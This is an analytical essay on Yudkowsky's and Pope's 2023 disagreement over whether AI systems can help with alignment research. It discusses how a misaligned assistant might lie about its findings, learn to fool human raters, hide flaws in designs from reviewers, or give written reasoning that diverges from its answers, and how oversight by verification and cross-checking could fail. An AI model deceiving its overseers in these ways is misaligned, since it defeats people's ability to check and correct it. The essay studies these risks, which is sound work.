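# Quintin Pope and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI can help with alignment research

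## What Yudkowsky said about asking an AI to solve alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment research develops methods for doing this and for telling whether they have worked. AI systems can already help with programming and science, so an obvious proposal is to have them help with alignment research too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, thinks alignment research is close to the worst job to give an AI. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic about alignment in general. Pope never directly addressed Yudkowsky's objection to AI help, but several of Pope's arguments are relevant to it.

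On 20 February 2023, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released a long interview in which Yudkowsky told hosts Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman why he expected AI to kill everyone. He returned shortly afterwards for a live Q&A with the show's audience, where he made his remarks about AI helping with alignment. Pope's long post, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, followed in March and responded to the original episode.

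### The question and the answer

According to the *Transcript* of the Q&A, Hoffman first asked how much hope Yudkowsky placed in human ingenuity. Yudkowsky said not much, because most newcomers to alignment invent the same handful of bad solutions, and many people with grants do pretend work so that they have progress to show. Adams then asked whether people could instead ask a "reasonably intelligent, maybe almost superintelligent AI" how to fix the alignment problem, and get an answer.

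Yudkowsky began his reply by considering a different kind of AI, a superintelligence. He said it could certainly give people an answer if something made it want to.

According to the *Full Transcript* of the main episode, Yudkowsky defined a superintelligence as something that can beat any human, and the entire human civilisation, at all cognitive tasks. He compared it to the chess engine Stockfish. A human player can't find a better move than Stockfish's without consulting a stronger engine, and all of humanity would be in the same position with a superintelligence on every subject.

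By definition, a machine like that can solve alignment if anyone can, and nobody can outwit it, so the only open question is what its goals are. Adams's machine, by contrast, might not be able to solve alignment, or might help with only parts of the work. Its lies might be clumsy, and people might survive discovering them. Yudkowsky accepts that some systems are weak enough that people can safely make mistakes with them. In the episode, he put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero.

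Yudkowsky probably didn't just mishear the question. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's site, he argues that people can't save themselves with a "passively safe" AI, meaning one too weak to do serious harm whatever its goals. He thinks such an AI would also be too weak to stop someone else from building a dangerous one. If the same reasoning applies to alignment research, Adams's middle case disappears, because any AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous and one that can't solve it wouldn't be worth asking. But Yudkowsky didn't state this extra premise in the Q&A, and it ignores the possibility that many weak contributions could add up to something useful.

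### Three arguments in one reply

The rest of the reply runs together three arguments, about circularity, difficulty and verification. They reach very different distances down towards weaker systems.

Yudkowsky argued that asking a superintelligence to solve alignment is circular: "This reduces the problem of solving alignment to the problem of solving alignment." Even a superintelligence that knows the answer will share it only if it wants to. If its makers have built something that wants to give them correct answers about alignment, they have already aligned it, so they needed the solution before they could ask for it.

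Yudkowsky allows one exception. If Omega, an immensely powerful being from decision theory puzzles, arrived from a distant supercluster and offered the superintelligence a large enough reward, it would answer correctly even if it didn't care about humans at all. So his argument assumes that no ordinary incentive would have the same effect. That seems right for a superintelligence, since people have little to offer that it couldn't take, and no good way to check that its answer was correct.

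The circularity argument seems much less right for weaker systems. People were getting useful answers out of ChatGPT in February 2023 without having solved alignment in any sense Yudkowsky would recognise. The bar he sets in *AGI Ruin* is a powerful AI that carries out some superhuman engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a low bar for a superintelligence, but honest help from a modest research assistant is an even smaller request. If developers can get such help first, each generation of systems might help align the next, and whether that would work is an empirical question. The circularity argument is close to a tautology for superintelligence, but to answer what Adams asked, it needs the further claim that even modest help requires most of the full solution.

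**Difficulty.** Yudkowsky thinks that even if someone could align an AI well enough to get real work out of it, alignment would be a terrible choice of work, because it is one of the hardest tasks to align an AI on. He would instead aim for something comparable to his standard test task, now called the strawberry problem, in which an AI must copy a strawberry, identical down to the level of cells, without destroying the world. Nobody has the technology to do this, so the AI must be powerful enough to invent some, probably primitive nanotechnology. The task involves no moral subtleties, and Yudkowsky uses it to argue that people don't know how to aim a powerful AI even at something this simple.

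Copying strawberries wouldn't save anyone, so Yudkowsky also gave an example that might: an AI that turns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, into Rubik's cubes. That would stop a competitor from destroying the world two weeks later. He added that nobody should actually do this, since hunting down GPUs in the open world is needlessly hard to align. He preferred a system that thinks only about nanotechnology, meaning the physics, the chemistry and the synthesis pathways. An AI working on alignment, by contrast, has to think about AI design, computers, human beings, how hostile humans might break a system, and even distant superintelligences that might exploit the AI's own imagination of them. The knowledge it needs to defend against attacks is largely what it would need to carry them out.

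Yudkowsky assumes here that one system has to master all of these subjects, and that some narrower task would be enough to prevent disaster. Neither assumption applies easily to weaker systems. Researchers can split alignment work up, and an AI that reruns an experiment or looks for a bug in someone's code doesn't need a theory of adversarial superintelligences. Building a safer, narrower system is also harder than it sounds. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, and Yudkowsky said earlier in the same Q&A that an AI trained this way probably understands some things about humans. Keeping such a model away from alignment research doesn't limit its knowledge to chemistry. His argument still supports the more limited claim that the more of the whole problem an AI takes on, the more it has to think in dangerous ways.

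Yudkowsky's last argument, which takes up only a few sentences at the end, is about verification. Verification means checking whether a piece of work is correct, while people in this debate call producing the work generation. Yudkowsky asked how you can even tell whether an AI is lying about alignment. He said his listeners couldn't easily tell whether he was telling them the truth about it, but would find it much easier to check what he said about the tensile strength of sapphire (how hard you can pull on it before it breaks).

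This argument doesn't depend on the AI being superintelligent. Yudkowsky's own example of a source that people can't check is himself. An AI of roughly expert level would put its users in the same position, and a sincere mistake that nobody can spot would do as much damage as a lie. A weaker system is presumably worse at constructing a convincing falsehood, which helps somewhat. Yudkowsky has to assume that the claims that matter in alignment, like his own forecasts and unlike the sapphire, can't be tested before people have to rely on them. He asserted this in the Q&A but didn't argue for it. Of the three arguments, this one most directly answers Adams's question.

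### Earlier versions of the claim

Nobody in the main episode asks about AI doing alignment research. Adams comes closest when he asks why people can't build a lot of good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows how to create any good AIs, and that the first very powerful AI will kill everybody before anyone can learn how. This resembles the circularity argument, but it concerns using AIs to fight other AIs, not to do research.

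Yudkowsky saw a similar verification problem with human researchers, because he thought few people could competently judge their work on alignment. Hoffman asks what he would do with god-like control over AI development for the 2020s. Yudkowsky says he would shut down the large GPU clusters and put the world's brilliant scientists on an island to work on alignment. He would then need a system to filter their output before it reached him for a thumbs up or thumbs down, because most of them wouldn't be productive and government bureaucrats couldn't tell which ones were.

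*AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, makes the point more generally. Item 30 is about whether people can check an AI's plan for a "pivotal act", a single large action, such as destroying all the GPUs, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't already perform such an act, the AI's plan must use facts about the world that they don't have, so they can't work out all its consequences from their own knowledge. If they could, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once people have checked it. MIRI's later edited version keeps this item's wording.

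Item 30 concerns plans for acting on the world, so it doesn't clearly cover all alignment research. A proposed method for aligning a superintelligence looks like a pivotal output, because its consequences arrive when somebody builds the system, but a diagnosis of why a small model misbehaves doesn't. The item is also in some tension with the preference Yudkowsky expressed in the Q&A, because a design for world-saving nanotechnology would itself be a pivotal output, which humans couldn't safely check. Presumably he would say that nanotechnology is merely less hopeless. Item 38 bears on research more directly. In it he writes that the AI safety field has no "recognition function" for telling whether progress is real, and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. In item 40 he adds that celebrated geniuses from other fields couldn't tell good alignment work from bad, and neither could the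 people funding them.

### The interview with Dwarkesh Patel

Yudkowsky discussed asking an AI to solve alignment most fully on 6 April 2023, in a four-hour interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Pope's post came out earlier, so it can't be a response to the interview. The interview matters here because the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked about systems near human level and kept pressing, which Adams hadn't done.

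Patel mainly argued that verification is much easier than generation in most domains. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was what made alignment the nightmare case. If an AI tells you how a protein folds, you can check with crystallography. Asked whether confirming a new alignment solution would be easier than coming up with one, he said "Basically no" and gave two reasons.

One is about timing. The AI proposes a scheme and predicts how a system built with it will behave while that system is still too weak to kill anyone. All the predictions come true. Then the developers make the system so strong that their safety depends on the scheme, and it fails and they die. The predictions had been checked only on the weaker system. Yudkowsky compared this to an investment manager who shows you a toy model and assures you that it's exactly like the strategy he will use on your money. The strength of the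 argument depends on how different the dangerous situation is from the safe ones, which he and Pope also disagreed about.

The other reason is that the field has struggled to judge even human authors. Yudkowsky said effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher he regards as his main technical opponent. Both are honest humans, and people still can't figure out who is right. Patel thought it would be easier if each had put forward a concrete proposal, down to pseudocode. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought the code wouldn't show what happens when a system becomes dangerously smart. Patel's objection has some merit, since a decade of argument about machines that don't exist is weak evidence about how well people would judge a specific method. But the dispute does show that people can fail to work out who is right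 even when the authors are honest and intelligent.

In a later segment, "Can AIs help with alignment?", Patel tried several ways out:

- *Human ratings.* Yudkowsky thought that people voting AI proposals up and down would train the AI to exploit its readers, himself included. If developers kept making an AI smarter until he started voting for its ideas, it would have found out how to fool him.
- *Mathematical proof.* Anyone who can state the theorem that such a proof would have to establish has nearly solved alignment already. If the AI supplies the theorem as well, people have to trust its informal account of what the theorem means, and that is the weak point.
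- *Publishing the proposal and letting everyone attack it.* This, Yudkowsky said, is what the field already does with his claims and Christiano's.

Patel also brought up the Manhattan Project, where the government gave Robert Oppenheimer a job, checked the designs and got its bomb. Yudkowsky answered that Oppenheimer could not have configured a bomb to destroy the world and give him the moon. Someone who designs an AI for you may be able to do something like that. This is probably Yudkowsky's best reason for treating alignment differently from other technical work that people delegate and then inspect, and it applies to any AI that can hide something in a design from its reviewers.

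Asked later what might get humanity through, Yudkowsky said that having more people suggest ideas wouldn't help, because "the verifier is broken". He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, where he said people can see the results and verify that they're good, "unlike a bunch of other stuff in alignment". He wanted to offer $100 billion in prizes for it.

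## What Pope's post says about AI help and about checking it

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* goes through claims Yudkowsky made in the Bankless episode, in order, and explains why Pope disagrees with each. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%, and wrote the post partly because people had complained that optimists don't engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. His own research programme, shard theory, looks at how human values form and how developers might guide a similar process in AI, but he doesn't present it as a fix. He mostly argues that Yudkowsky hasn't shown alignment to be impossible with the methods developers already use.

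The most important of those methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which outputs they prefer, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, wrote that the score roughly captures the preferences of human adults. So RLHF teaches a model to do what people approve of, including any mistakes they approve of.

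The body of Pope's post never discusses asking an AI to solve alignment. Anyone who wants an answer to Yudkowsky's Q&A claim has to assemble it from arguments Pope made for other purposes. It would go roughly like this:

- AI systems will be useful for alignment research before they can overpower humanity, because abilities grow smoothly and unevenly.
- Developers can steer them towards this work, because many recorded examples of it exist.
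- People can supervise the work in small steps.
- The training process isn't an adversary, so there's no particular reason to expect a lying assistant.

### The pieces of the objection

Pope thinks Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence, an AI that beats all of humanity at every cognitive task, is far too demanding. An AI could transform or endanger the world while still being worse than people at some things, and Pope considers this the most likely outcome. His example was GPT-4, which in March 2023 beat most people on a range of hard exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. He expects abilities to rise smoothly, though not necessarily slowly, without a sudden jump from an AI with uneven abilities to one that is better than people at everything.

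Yudkowsky had used Go as evidence for sudden jumps, since programs went from competing with professionals to beating the world champion in about a year. Pope replies that single tasks often show sudden gains, but that competence across a wide range of tasks improves much more evenly. He says DeepMind could probably train a superhuman list-sorting model in about a second, and that nobody should conclude anything about general intelligence from that. This is a decent reply about general ability, but it helps less with a particular skill, such as alignment research or hacking, because on Pope's own account single skills can jump.

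Developers also have to get a capable system to do the work. Pope argues that how easily they can train a model to do something depends on how much data demonstrates it. Yudkowsky's test task, duplicating a strawberry cell by cell, is about the worst possible one for this method because nobody has ever done it. There are many more examples of people acting on human values, and Pope also lists alignment research papers, chatbots being helpful and honest, and people overseeing AI models. These examples are close to what an alignment assistant would need to do, although Pope was only explaining why the strawberry problem is a bad test.

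But a model trained on many alignment papers mainly learns what alignment research looks like. Yudkowsky thinks most of that research is worthless, and Pope thinks some well-known parts of it rest on bad analogies to evolution, so neither should want an AI that reproduces the average paper. Training data can make a model behave like a cooperative researcher much more easily than it can make the model's conclusions correct.

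Pope comes closest to the Q&A question when he suggests how to duplicate a strawberry. He would train an AI on broader goals that have plenty of data, such as following instructions, doing scientific research and not disrupting things. He would then try to combine "many steps of human-supervised, largely automated scientific research" to produce a duplicate strawberry. The AI would have many values besides copying strawberries, just as the best poem-writing AIs are general language models applied to poetry.

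Pope's suggestion becomes a proposal for AI-assisted alignment research if the task is alignment instead of making a strawberry, but the supervisors' job is then much harder. They can examine each attempted strawberry under a microscope, and if a batch of cells fails, they usually lose only that batch. With alignment research, they have to decide whether an argument about a future system is sound, or whether they can learn anything about a large model from a small experiment. Pope's suggestion is only a few sentences long and doesn't cover how they would do that.

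The claim that training isn't an adversary comes from Pope's attack on the "security mindset", the habit of asking how a design could fail, especially against an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky recommends this habit for alignment, but Pope thinks it's the wrong approach to training AIs to have good values, because there usually isn't an opponent. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt, and soon it blocks almost none. An alignment technique that works 99% of the time doesn't decay like this, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, isn't an opponent searching for ways around it. Users do attack finished models, and in 2023 a clever prompter could quickly get ChatGPT to break OpenAI's rules, but ChatGPT wasn't steering ordinary conversations towards its own jailbreak.

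Pope concedes that a bad enough alignment failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI, but he answers that a possible future AI can't make today's research adversarial. That's true, but the argument is weaker once AIs do the research. If the assistant itself came out of a failed training run, the adversary is already doing the research and reporting on it. Pope thinks this is unlikely. In a footnote, he rejects the idea that gradient descent tends to create a hidden optimiser that manipulates its own training. His reasons include that the idea relies on bad analogies to evolution and that such an optimiser would have few ways to influence training.

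Training can produce misleading help even without an adversary. Pope discusses why humans like ice cream, a food that didn't exist when they evolved, and concludes that developers shouldn't reward AIs for bad actions, since learners do more of whatever earns them reward. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards. If the people rating an AI research assistant mistake a persuasive bad argument for a good one and reward it, then by Pope's principle they will get more arguments like it.

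### Does the help come before the danger?

If abilities are as uneven as Pope expects, AI will very likely be good at some alignment tasks, such as writing the code for experiments, before it can take over the world. That answers anyone who says AI can't help at all, but it doesn't show that AI will be able to do the hard parts in time. A system could also be superhuman at hacking or persuasion while still a mediocre alignment researcher. Pope says risky systems may be worse than people at some tasks, and his post doesn't rule out alignment research as one of them.

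The post itself contains a reason to expect this. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, because Go has a simple, known objective and a computer can play and score any number of games. Pope writes that open-ended work like scientific research is different, because DeepMind can't mass-produce examples of new discoveries and has no objective measure of what each one is worth. He uses this to argue that progress in Go is a poor guide to progress in general intelligence. But it also suggests that AI will improve fastest at skills that computers can score automatically. Breaking into a computer is easy to score, because you either got in or you didn't, while the value of a new idea about alignment is very hard to score. This makes it more plausible that AI will learn some dangerous skills before it gets good at alignment research.

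Pope has a partial answer elsewhere in the post. He thinks people should estimate how hard alignment research is largely from machine learning research in general, which offers far more examples. If the two are similar enough for that, an AI that is good at building AI should also be good at a lot of alignment research, and its help with alignment wouldn't come much later. Such an AI would also speed up the building of more powerful systems, and Pope doesn't discuss in the post which of the two would speed up more.

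### How people would know the help was good

Pope agrees with Yudkowsky about verification much more than the tone of the post suggests. Yudkowsky said in the episode that people become real experts in cryptography by breaking existing systems, and that some of them might do the same with AI. Pope replies that this works in computer security because it's easy to find out whether you've broken something. "In alignment, we mostly don't have such unambiguous signals," he writes. He says that typically somebody shares a new result or argument and everyone disagrees about how to interpret it.

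Pope gives two examples. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the basic source of reward for more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection refutes it, because the objection depends on beliefs about powerful minds that are hard to state precisely and hard to test. A footnote adds that someone could settle the matter by trying the scheme and watching it fail as predicted, which nobody had done. Yudkowsky thinks people wouldn't survive that experiment with a superintelligence.

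Pope's other example concerns "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in a search process and hijack it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described the possibility, and a poster called DaemonicSigil then found a case in which gradient descent produces one. The case was very unlike normal deep learning, so nobody knew what to conclude from it. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, which is still far fewer than in any realistic system. The results were very different and weakly suggested that demons become rarer as dimensions increase, but people disagreed about that too. Pope calls such outcomes very typical of alignment research.

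This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint in *AGI Ruin* that the field can't recognise real progress. Pope concludes instead that the ways of forming beliefs and identifying experts developed in computer security probably don't suit alignment. But the lack of clear signals is just as much a problem for someone supervising an AI researcher. If a model could produce a new proposal like Hibbard's every minute, and each one met an objection like the smiley-face one, people would mostly have more to argue about.

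The demons example is a bit more encouraging, because part of the delay was that nobody had run a bigger experiment. An AI that is good at programming could run many versions of the experiment at different sizes, and people could check the code and rerun it. They might still disagree about what the results meant for real systems, but they would have much better evidence. This is probably the best case for AI help in Pope's examples, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the AI's opinions about alignment.

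Pope also points out that Yudkowsky was wrong about how hard it was to get GANs (generative adversarial networks, a method for training image generators) to work. Yudkowsky was attacking a plan of Paul Christiano's, which he described as building a "weird recursive stack" of neural optimisers. He said that in a world where this worked on the first try, GANs would have worked on the first try too. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they did, with less than a day's work. It's fair to count this against Yudkowsky's intuitions about machine learning. But Goodfellow could see from the pictures that the method worked, and researchers have no such easy test for whether a stack of AIs is trustworthy.

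### Cross-checking training runs

Pope does offer one idea about checking, in a footnote to the claim that a 99% reliable alignment technique is very close to a full solution. He expects there are "pretty straightforward ways" to get from 99% to nearly 100%. Developers could train several models and combine them, have the models check each other, or search for inputs on which they behave differently. They could also transplant some of one model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) into another and see whether the second model becomes less aligned.

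As a made-up example, suppose developers train three models with a method that fails 1% of the time, and go with the majority. If the failures are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two runs fail. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the failure rate of a single run.

Now suppose each run still fails 1% of the time, but half of those failures have a single cause that affects all three runs, such as an error in the human ratings they all learned from. The shared cause alone makes the majority wrong 0.5% of the time, and the remaining independent failures add less than 0.01%. The majority is then wrong about half as often as a single run. Training a hundred more runs doesn't help, because they all learn from the same bad ratings.

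Elsewhere in his post, Pope argues that similar training produces similar minds, which makes shared failures look likely. He cites work in which researchers stitched together models from different training runs, and a paper on training an image classifier by adjusting only 40 of its nearly 30 million parameters. From this he argues that future AIs will come from a small and fairly human-like region of the space of possible minds. If he's right, two runs of the same method will probably also go wrong in similar ways, and searching for inputs on which they differ would miss the failures they share. Developers could make the runs less alike by varying the data, the raters and the training method. That might reduce the shared failures considerably, but developers would then have to establish that each method is reliable.

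They also need to know that the method works 99% of the time, which means counting its failures, including any that occur only when nobody is checking. The transplant test has the same problem, since somebody must be able to tell that the second model has become less aligned. Cross-checking can improve a test that already works fairly well, but it doesn't provide one. It has the same strengths and weaknesses when the AIs review alignment research instead of each other's values. Three models might well catch a random slip in a proof, but they could all miss a false assumption that is common in the literature they learned from.

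### Pope's later writing

Pope came closer to the subject later in 2023, though we can't tell from these later pieces what he had in mind in March. On 11 April, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argued against the idea that AI will suddenly become much more capable and more general while alignment techniques stop working. He still thought a fast takeoff was possible, and one of his two routes to it was AIs contributing to research that makes AI more capable, rather than to alignment research. He expected this progress to leave room for experiments, and thought most alignment techniques would keep working with ordinary engineering.

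He also said that researchers should measure this, and could start right away by testing whether a particular capabilities advance makes a particular alignment technique less effective. Pope doesn't say so, but an AI could do much of that work, and people could check it by rerunning the tests. His main exception was for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. A new architecture may need new tools, which made him more sceptical of interpretability as an alignment approach. Five days earlier, Yudkowsky had named interpretability as the one area where people can verify progress.

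On 29 April, Pope, Dudney and colleagues published *Research agenda*, about AIs that help train their successors. They thought models were still "quite far from human-level at AI research", but already at or above human level on many simple tasks that involve selecting and cleaning up training data. Their main worry was that small errors could grow from one generation to the next. A model with a slight bias might filter its successor's data in ways that strengthen it, or the meanings of a model's words might drift until people could no longer easily verify why it made a decision. They mentioned a case in which reinforcement learning made a model's final answers to maths problems more accurate while its written reasoning contained more mistakes.

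The agenda also proposes a specific way for AI to help with alignment research. Developers often don't know all the ways extra training has changed a model. Pope and colleagues wanted to collect text from the model before and after the training, cluster it by content, and have another model label each cluster. If 90% of a cluster labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the newer version, the training may have made the model more positive about geese. A language model would then judge whether each change matched what the developers intended or looked unexpected or dangerous. Pope and colleagues hoped a largely automated version would speed up alignment research. They also listed ways it could go wrong, including misleading labels and clusters that mix positive and negative statements about the same thing.

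In this scheme, people can read the text in a cluster themselves, so they can catch many of the AI's mistakes. The AI's job is much smaller than the one Yudkowsky discussed, and an AI that did it badly would probably waste the researchers' time or miss a problem. Missing a problem could still be serious if developers relied on the tool to determine whether a model was safe.

Pope made his broadest claim about AI help in "AI is easy to control", an essay he and the AI researcher Nora Belrose published shortly before Byrnes responded on 1 December 2023. They argued that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this could apparently continue up to very high levels of capability. They put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, they also pointed out that developers can reset an AI's memory after each experiment and repeat the experiment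 exactly, which psychologists can't do with people.

The argument about generations depends on every step working. Each generation has to catch the faults of a more capable one, including faults it may share. The April agenda had explained how small errors can compound over this kind of sequence. Pope and Belrose may be right that the errors stay small enough to correct. Repeatable experiments help, at least with faults that show up in them.

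Pope's clearest statement about whether aligned AI or dangerous AI will come first is in a comment replying to *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical response that was online by 3 December. He argued that human values are easy for a model to learn and act on, so as models become more capable, developers will have an aligned AI before they have one that could destroy civilisation by itself. This argument is about values, and an AI with good values could still be a poor alignment researcher. In another comment, under an essay he had posted that September, Pope wrote that even simple techniques like RLHF would most likely work on superhuman models. If so, an AI's research ability would matter less, because little of the alignment problem would be left for it to solve.

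## The replies from Yudkowsky and from commenters who share his concerns

Yudkowsky replied to Pope in a few short comments and did not mention using AI for alignment research. Other commenters on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* came closer to the subject. Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, answered the post almost section by section. Elsewhere in the thread, commenters discussed stopping AI development near human level and getting help from the systems that exist by then.

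### Yudkowsky's exchange with Pope

Yudkowsky called the post "kinda long" and asked Pope for his strongest point, so he could test whether it held up. He also wondered why Pope had answered an off-the-cuff podcast when more detailed arguments were available. Pope told another commenter that he had started by trying to answer every argument for doom he'd ever heard, but kept getting discouraged because there were so many. Limiting the post to the podcast let him finish it, and it came to over 9,000 words.

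Pope pointed to his section on whether current AI improves itself. He was "pretty sure" Yudkowsky was wrong there, though he was more interested in hearing about evolution. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He said he had only meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs a copy. Pope admitted that this reading hadn't occurred to him, because he sees a person's lifelong learning and a single run of a finished model as completely different things.

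Pope added the correction to his post and argued that the corrected claim was wrong too. A model can learn a new task from instructions, or do better on a coding problem by first writing a plan, without any change to its weights. Pope thought these gains don't always last because OpenAI doesn't train its models to keep them. OpenAI does sometimes train on what users type, which made ChatGPT much harder to jailbreak.

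This has a small bearing on AI research assistants, though neither Pope nor Yudkowsky made the connection. People can test a fixed model and then use that same model, but one that keeps learning during use may no longer be the model they tested.

In another comment, Yudkowsky suggested that Pope pick one item from the "List of Lethalities" in *AGI Ruin* to engage with. Pope had already done so seven months earlier, in a post about item 16. Yudkowsky argues there that training an AI very hard on an exact goal doesn't make it pursue that goal in new environments. His evidence is that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans don't explicitly try to do that. Pope had argued that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Alex Turner, who also defends shard theory, disputed Yudkowsky's claim that evolution is the only case we know about. Turner thinks human values fail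 to match the brain's own reward system in a similar way, which would give billions of cases.

Item 16 has some bearing on Yudkowsky's circularity argument. If good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations, rewarding an AI for honest answers won't guarantee honest research later. But Pope and Yudkowsky never discussed the items about whether people can check an AI's plans or recognise progress in alignment. Some readers were angry that Yudkowsky had dismissed such a long and careful critique. Others pointed out that he had already argued at length with Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, and might learn little from another debate.

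### Is anything thinking back?

Gray defended the security mindset, which Pope had rejected for AI training. Gray argued that software engineers typically think optimistically about how a system could work, while computer security people think about how it could break, because the system they deal with is "thinking back". Gray considers it a basic skill in alignment to look at a proposal and ask what happens if the AI thinks about it.

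Pope repeated that training isn't an adversary, but agreed that a security mindset would be appropriate once somebody had created a misaligned AI. He thought researchers should work on building AIs that don't game their specifications by satisfying the letter of a request while missing its point. He thought large pretrained models had brought enormous progress on this, and cited *Learning Which Features Matter*, a study of the language model RoBERTa. In that study, pretraining moved the model away from exploiting shortcuts in a limited set of examples and towards using appropriate knowledge of language.

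Gray accepted that training is neutral, but described it as a search for a program that scores well on a chosen objective and dataset, and said the program it finds may be hostile. Gray expected most objectives to miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, and so thought developers need a security mindset while choosing the objective. Gray also expected people to directly train AIs to do things that those people don't want, because they will pick a simple target over a correct one.

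Pope and Gray mostly disagree here about how often training goes wrong. Gray's caution seems right for AI research assistants, because someone reading an AI's report doesn't yet know whether that AI is misaligned.

Gray suggested that parts of the human mind can be deceptive, such as harmful stories people keep telling themselves. In reply, Pope compared the pretraining of language models to the visual cortex, which learns largely by prediction and has little influence over what data it gets. He granted that systems that do influence their future data can fall into self-reinforcing loops, but only by affecting data collection that people can see. He therefore thought such loops were much more amenable to scalable oversight, meaning methods intended to let people supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided.

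An AI that filters its successor's training data, as in Pope's April agenda, has this kind of influence. People can inspect the data it selects, but they may miss a slight bias spread over millions of documents.

### An assistant or a leader

Pope had complained that nobody could raise a human to care only about duplicating a strawberry. Byrnes at first read the strawberry problem the same way, but later decided that Yudkowsky's test only requires an AI that makes the copy without destroying the world, whatever its motives. An AI with ordinary human values and enough scientific ability would pass, so the test doesn't require the very strange kind of AI that wants nothing except a copied strawberry.

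Pope also argued that developers can most easily train an AI to do things people have often done. Gray replied that the strawberry example stands for tasks that need new science and engineering. Past examples may be enough to train a customer service bot, Gray wrote, but perhaps not AIs for senior positions in enormous research projects. Another commenter argued that powerful AI is powerful because it can work out how to do things that nobody knows how to do yet, so there are no examples of those things to learn from.

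Gray applied this to preventing people from deploying rogue AIs while not drastically limiting humanity's future, which we also don't have many examples of anyone doing. Gray thought that humans would have to figure out how to do it or, if that was too hard, create an AI that could, which would probably mean "an AI leader instead of an AI assistant".

This is a good challenge to Pope's idea of research in many supervised steps, because the supervisors have to know which steps to ask for. But Gray's options leave out humans working with AI assistants, who might do what humans couldn't alone. An assistant that runs a hundred experiments can change what its supervisors think is worth trying, without being in charge.

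Gray also thought that getting an AI to imitate basic human morality was relatively easy, but wouldn't be enough once AIs started replacing specialists. Medical ethics has a lot to do with the difficulty of being both a doctor and a human being, so it may be hard to work out what an AI doctor's ethics should be. The norms of science could have the same problem, because they rely partly on researchers having reputations to lose and not being able to write a thousand papers a week.

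### Do old methods work on new abilities?

Gray expected new abilities to bring new alignment problems. Suppose developers add a dataset to teach a language model to design proteins. Gray doubted that the methods that stopped a chatbot from offending people would also stop a "biologist-bot" from accidentally killing patients, unless those methods addressed the root of the problem.

Pope thought this belittled RLHF, which also helps models follow instructions and make fewer things up. If Gray meant the general technique, Pope thought the answer was obviously yes, because developers could apply RLHF to the bot's biological outputs. But he said RLHF doesn't work for "things you can't build a preference model of".

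That limit matters a lot for alignment research. Developers can train a model to predict which research proposals people prefer, but Yudkowsky doubts that people prefer the correct ones. Pope's answer about biology doesn't resolve that doubt, because a medical team can eventually find out whether a treatment harms patients, while a plan for aligning a superintelligence may not get such a test until it's too late.

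Pope also considered a bot trained with RLHF only on its language. If its written plans accurately describe its protein designs, controlling the plans controls the designs. If they don't, the training won't constrain the designs, but the bot also can't use its skill at planning in words to improve them.

This clever argument would be reassuring if it applied to AIs doing research, because people could then get some control over the work by supervising the explanation. But a plan might be accurate enough to help the AI and still leave out something its supervisors need to know. In the maths case from Pope's April agenda, a model's answers improved while its written reasoning got worse. And supervisors who were given a completely accurate description of a bad research idea would still have to recognise that it was bad.

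Gray attributed part of the disagreement to the "sharp left turn", and Pope answered with his April essay against that idea. In it he disputes an analogy often used to support the idea, in which evolution slowly built human minds that then improved far faster than evolution could improve them.

Gray's most relevant objection to AI help concerned the word "alignment". Pope treats alignment research as similar to machine learning research in general. Gray separated "ML alignment research", such as testing whether a model discriminates against protected groups, from "AI alignment research", such as finding out whether a model is deceiving people about how much it understands. Gray called the two related in some ways but "pretty deeply distinct", and thought Yudkowsky would consider ML alignment research mostly a distraction.

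If that's right, AI could speed up a lot of work called alignment research without getting much closer to solving the problem Yudkowsky worries about. In practice, though, the two overlap. Finding out whether a model is deceptive takes datasets, code and experiments, and an AI can help with all of those.

### Stopping near human level

Logan Riggs Smith started the exchange closest to the question Yudkowsky was asked on Bankless. He suggested that an AI with a good core of human values could recognise experiences likely to corrupt those values and avoid them, as people avoid addictive drugs. Gray replied that this was closer to a plan to have a strategy than to a specific strategy. Its success would depend entirely on the AI's values holding up as it became more capable.

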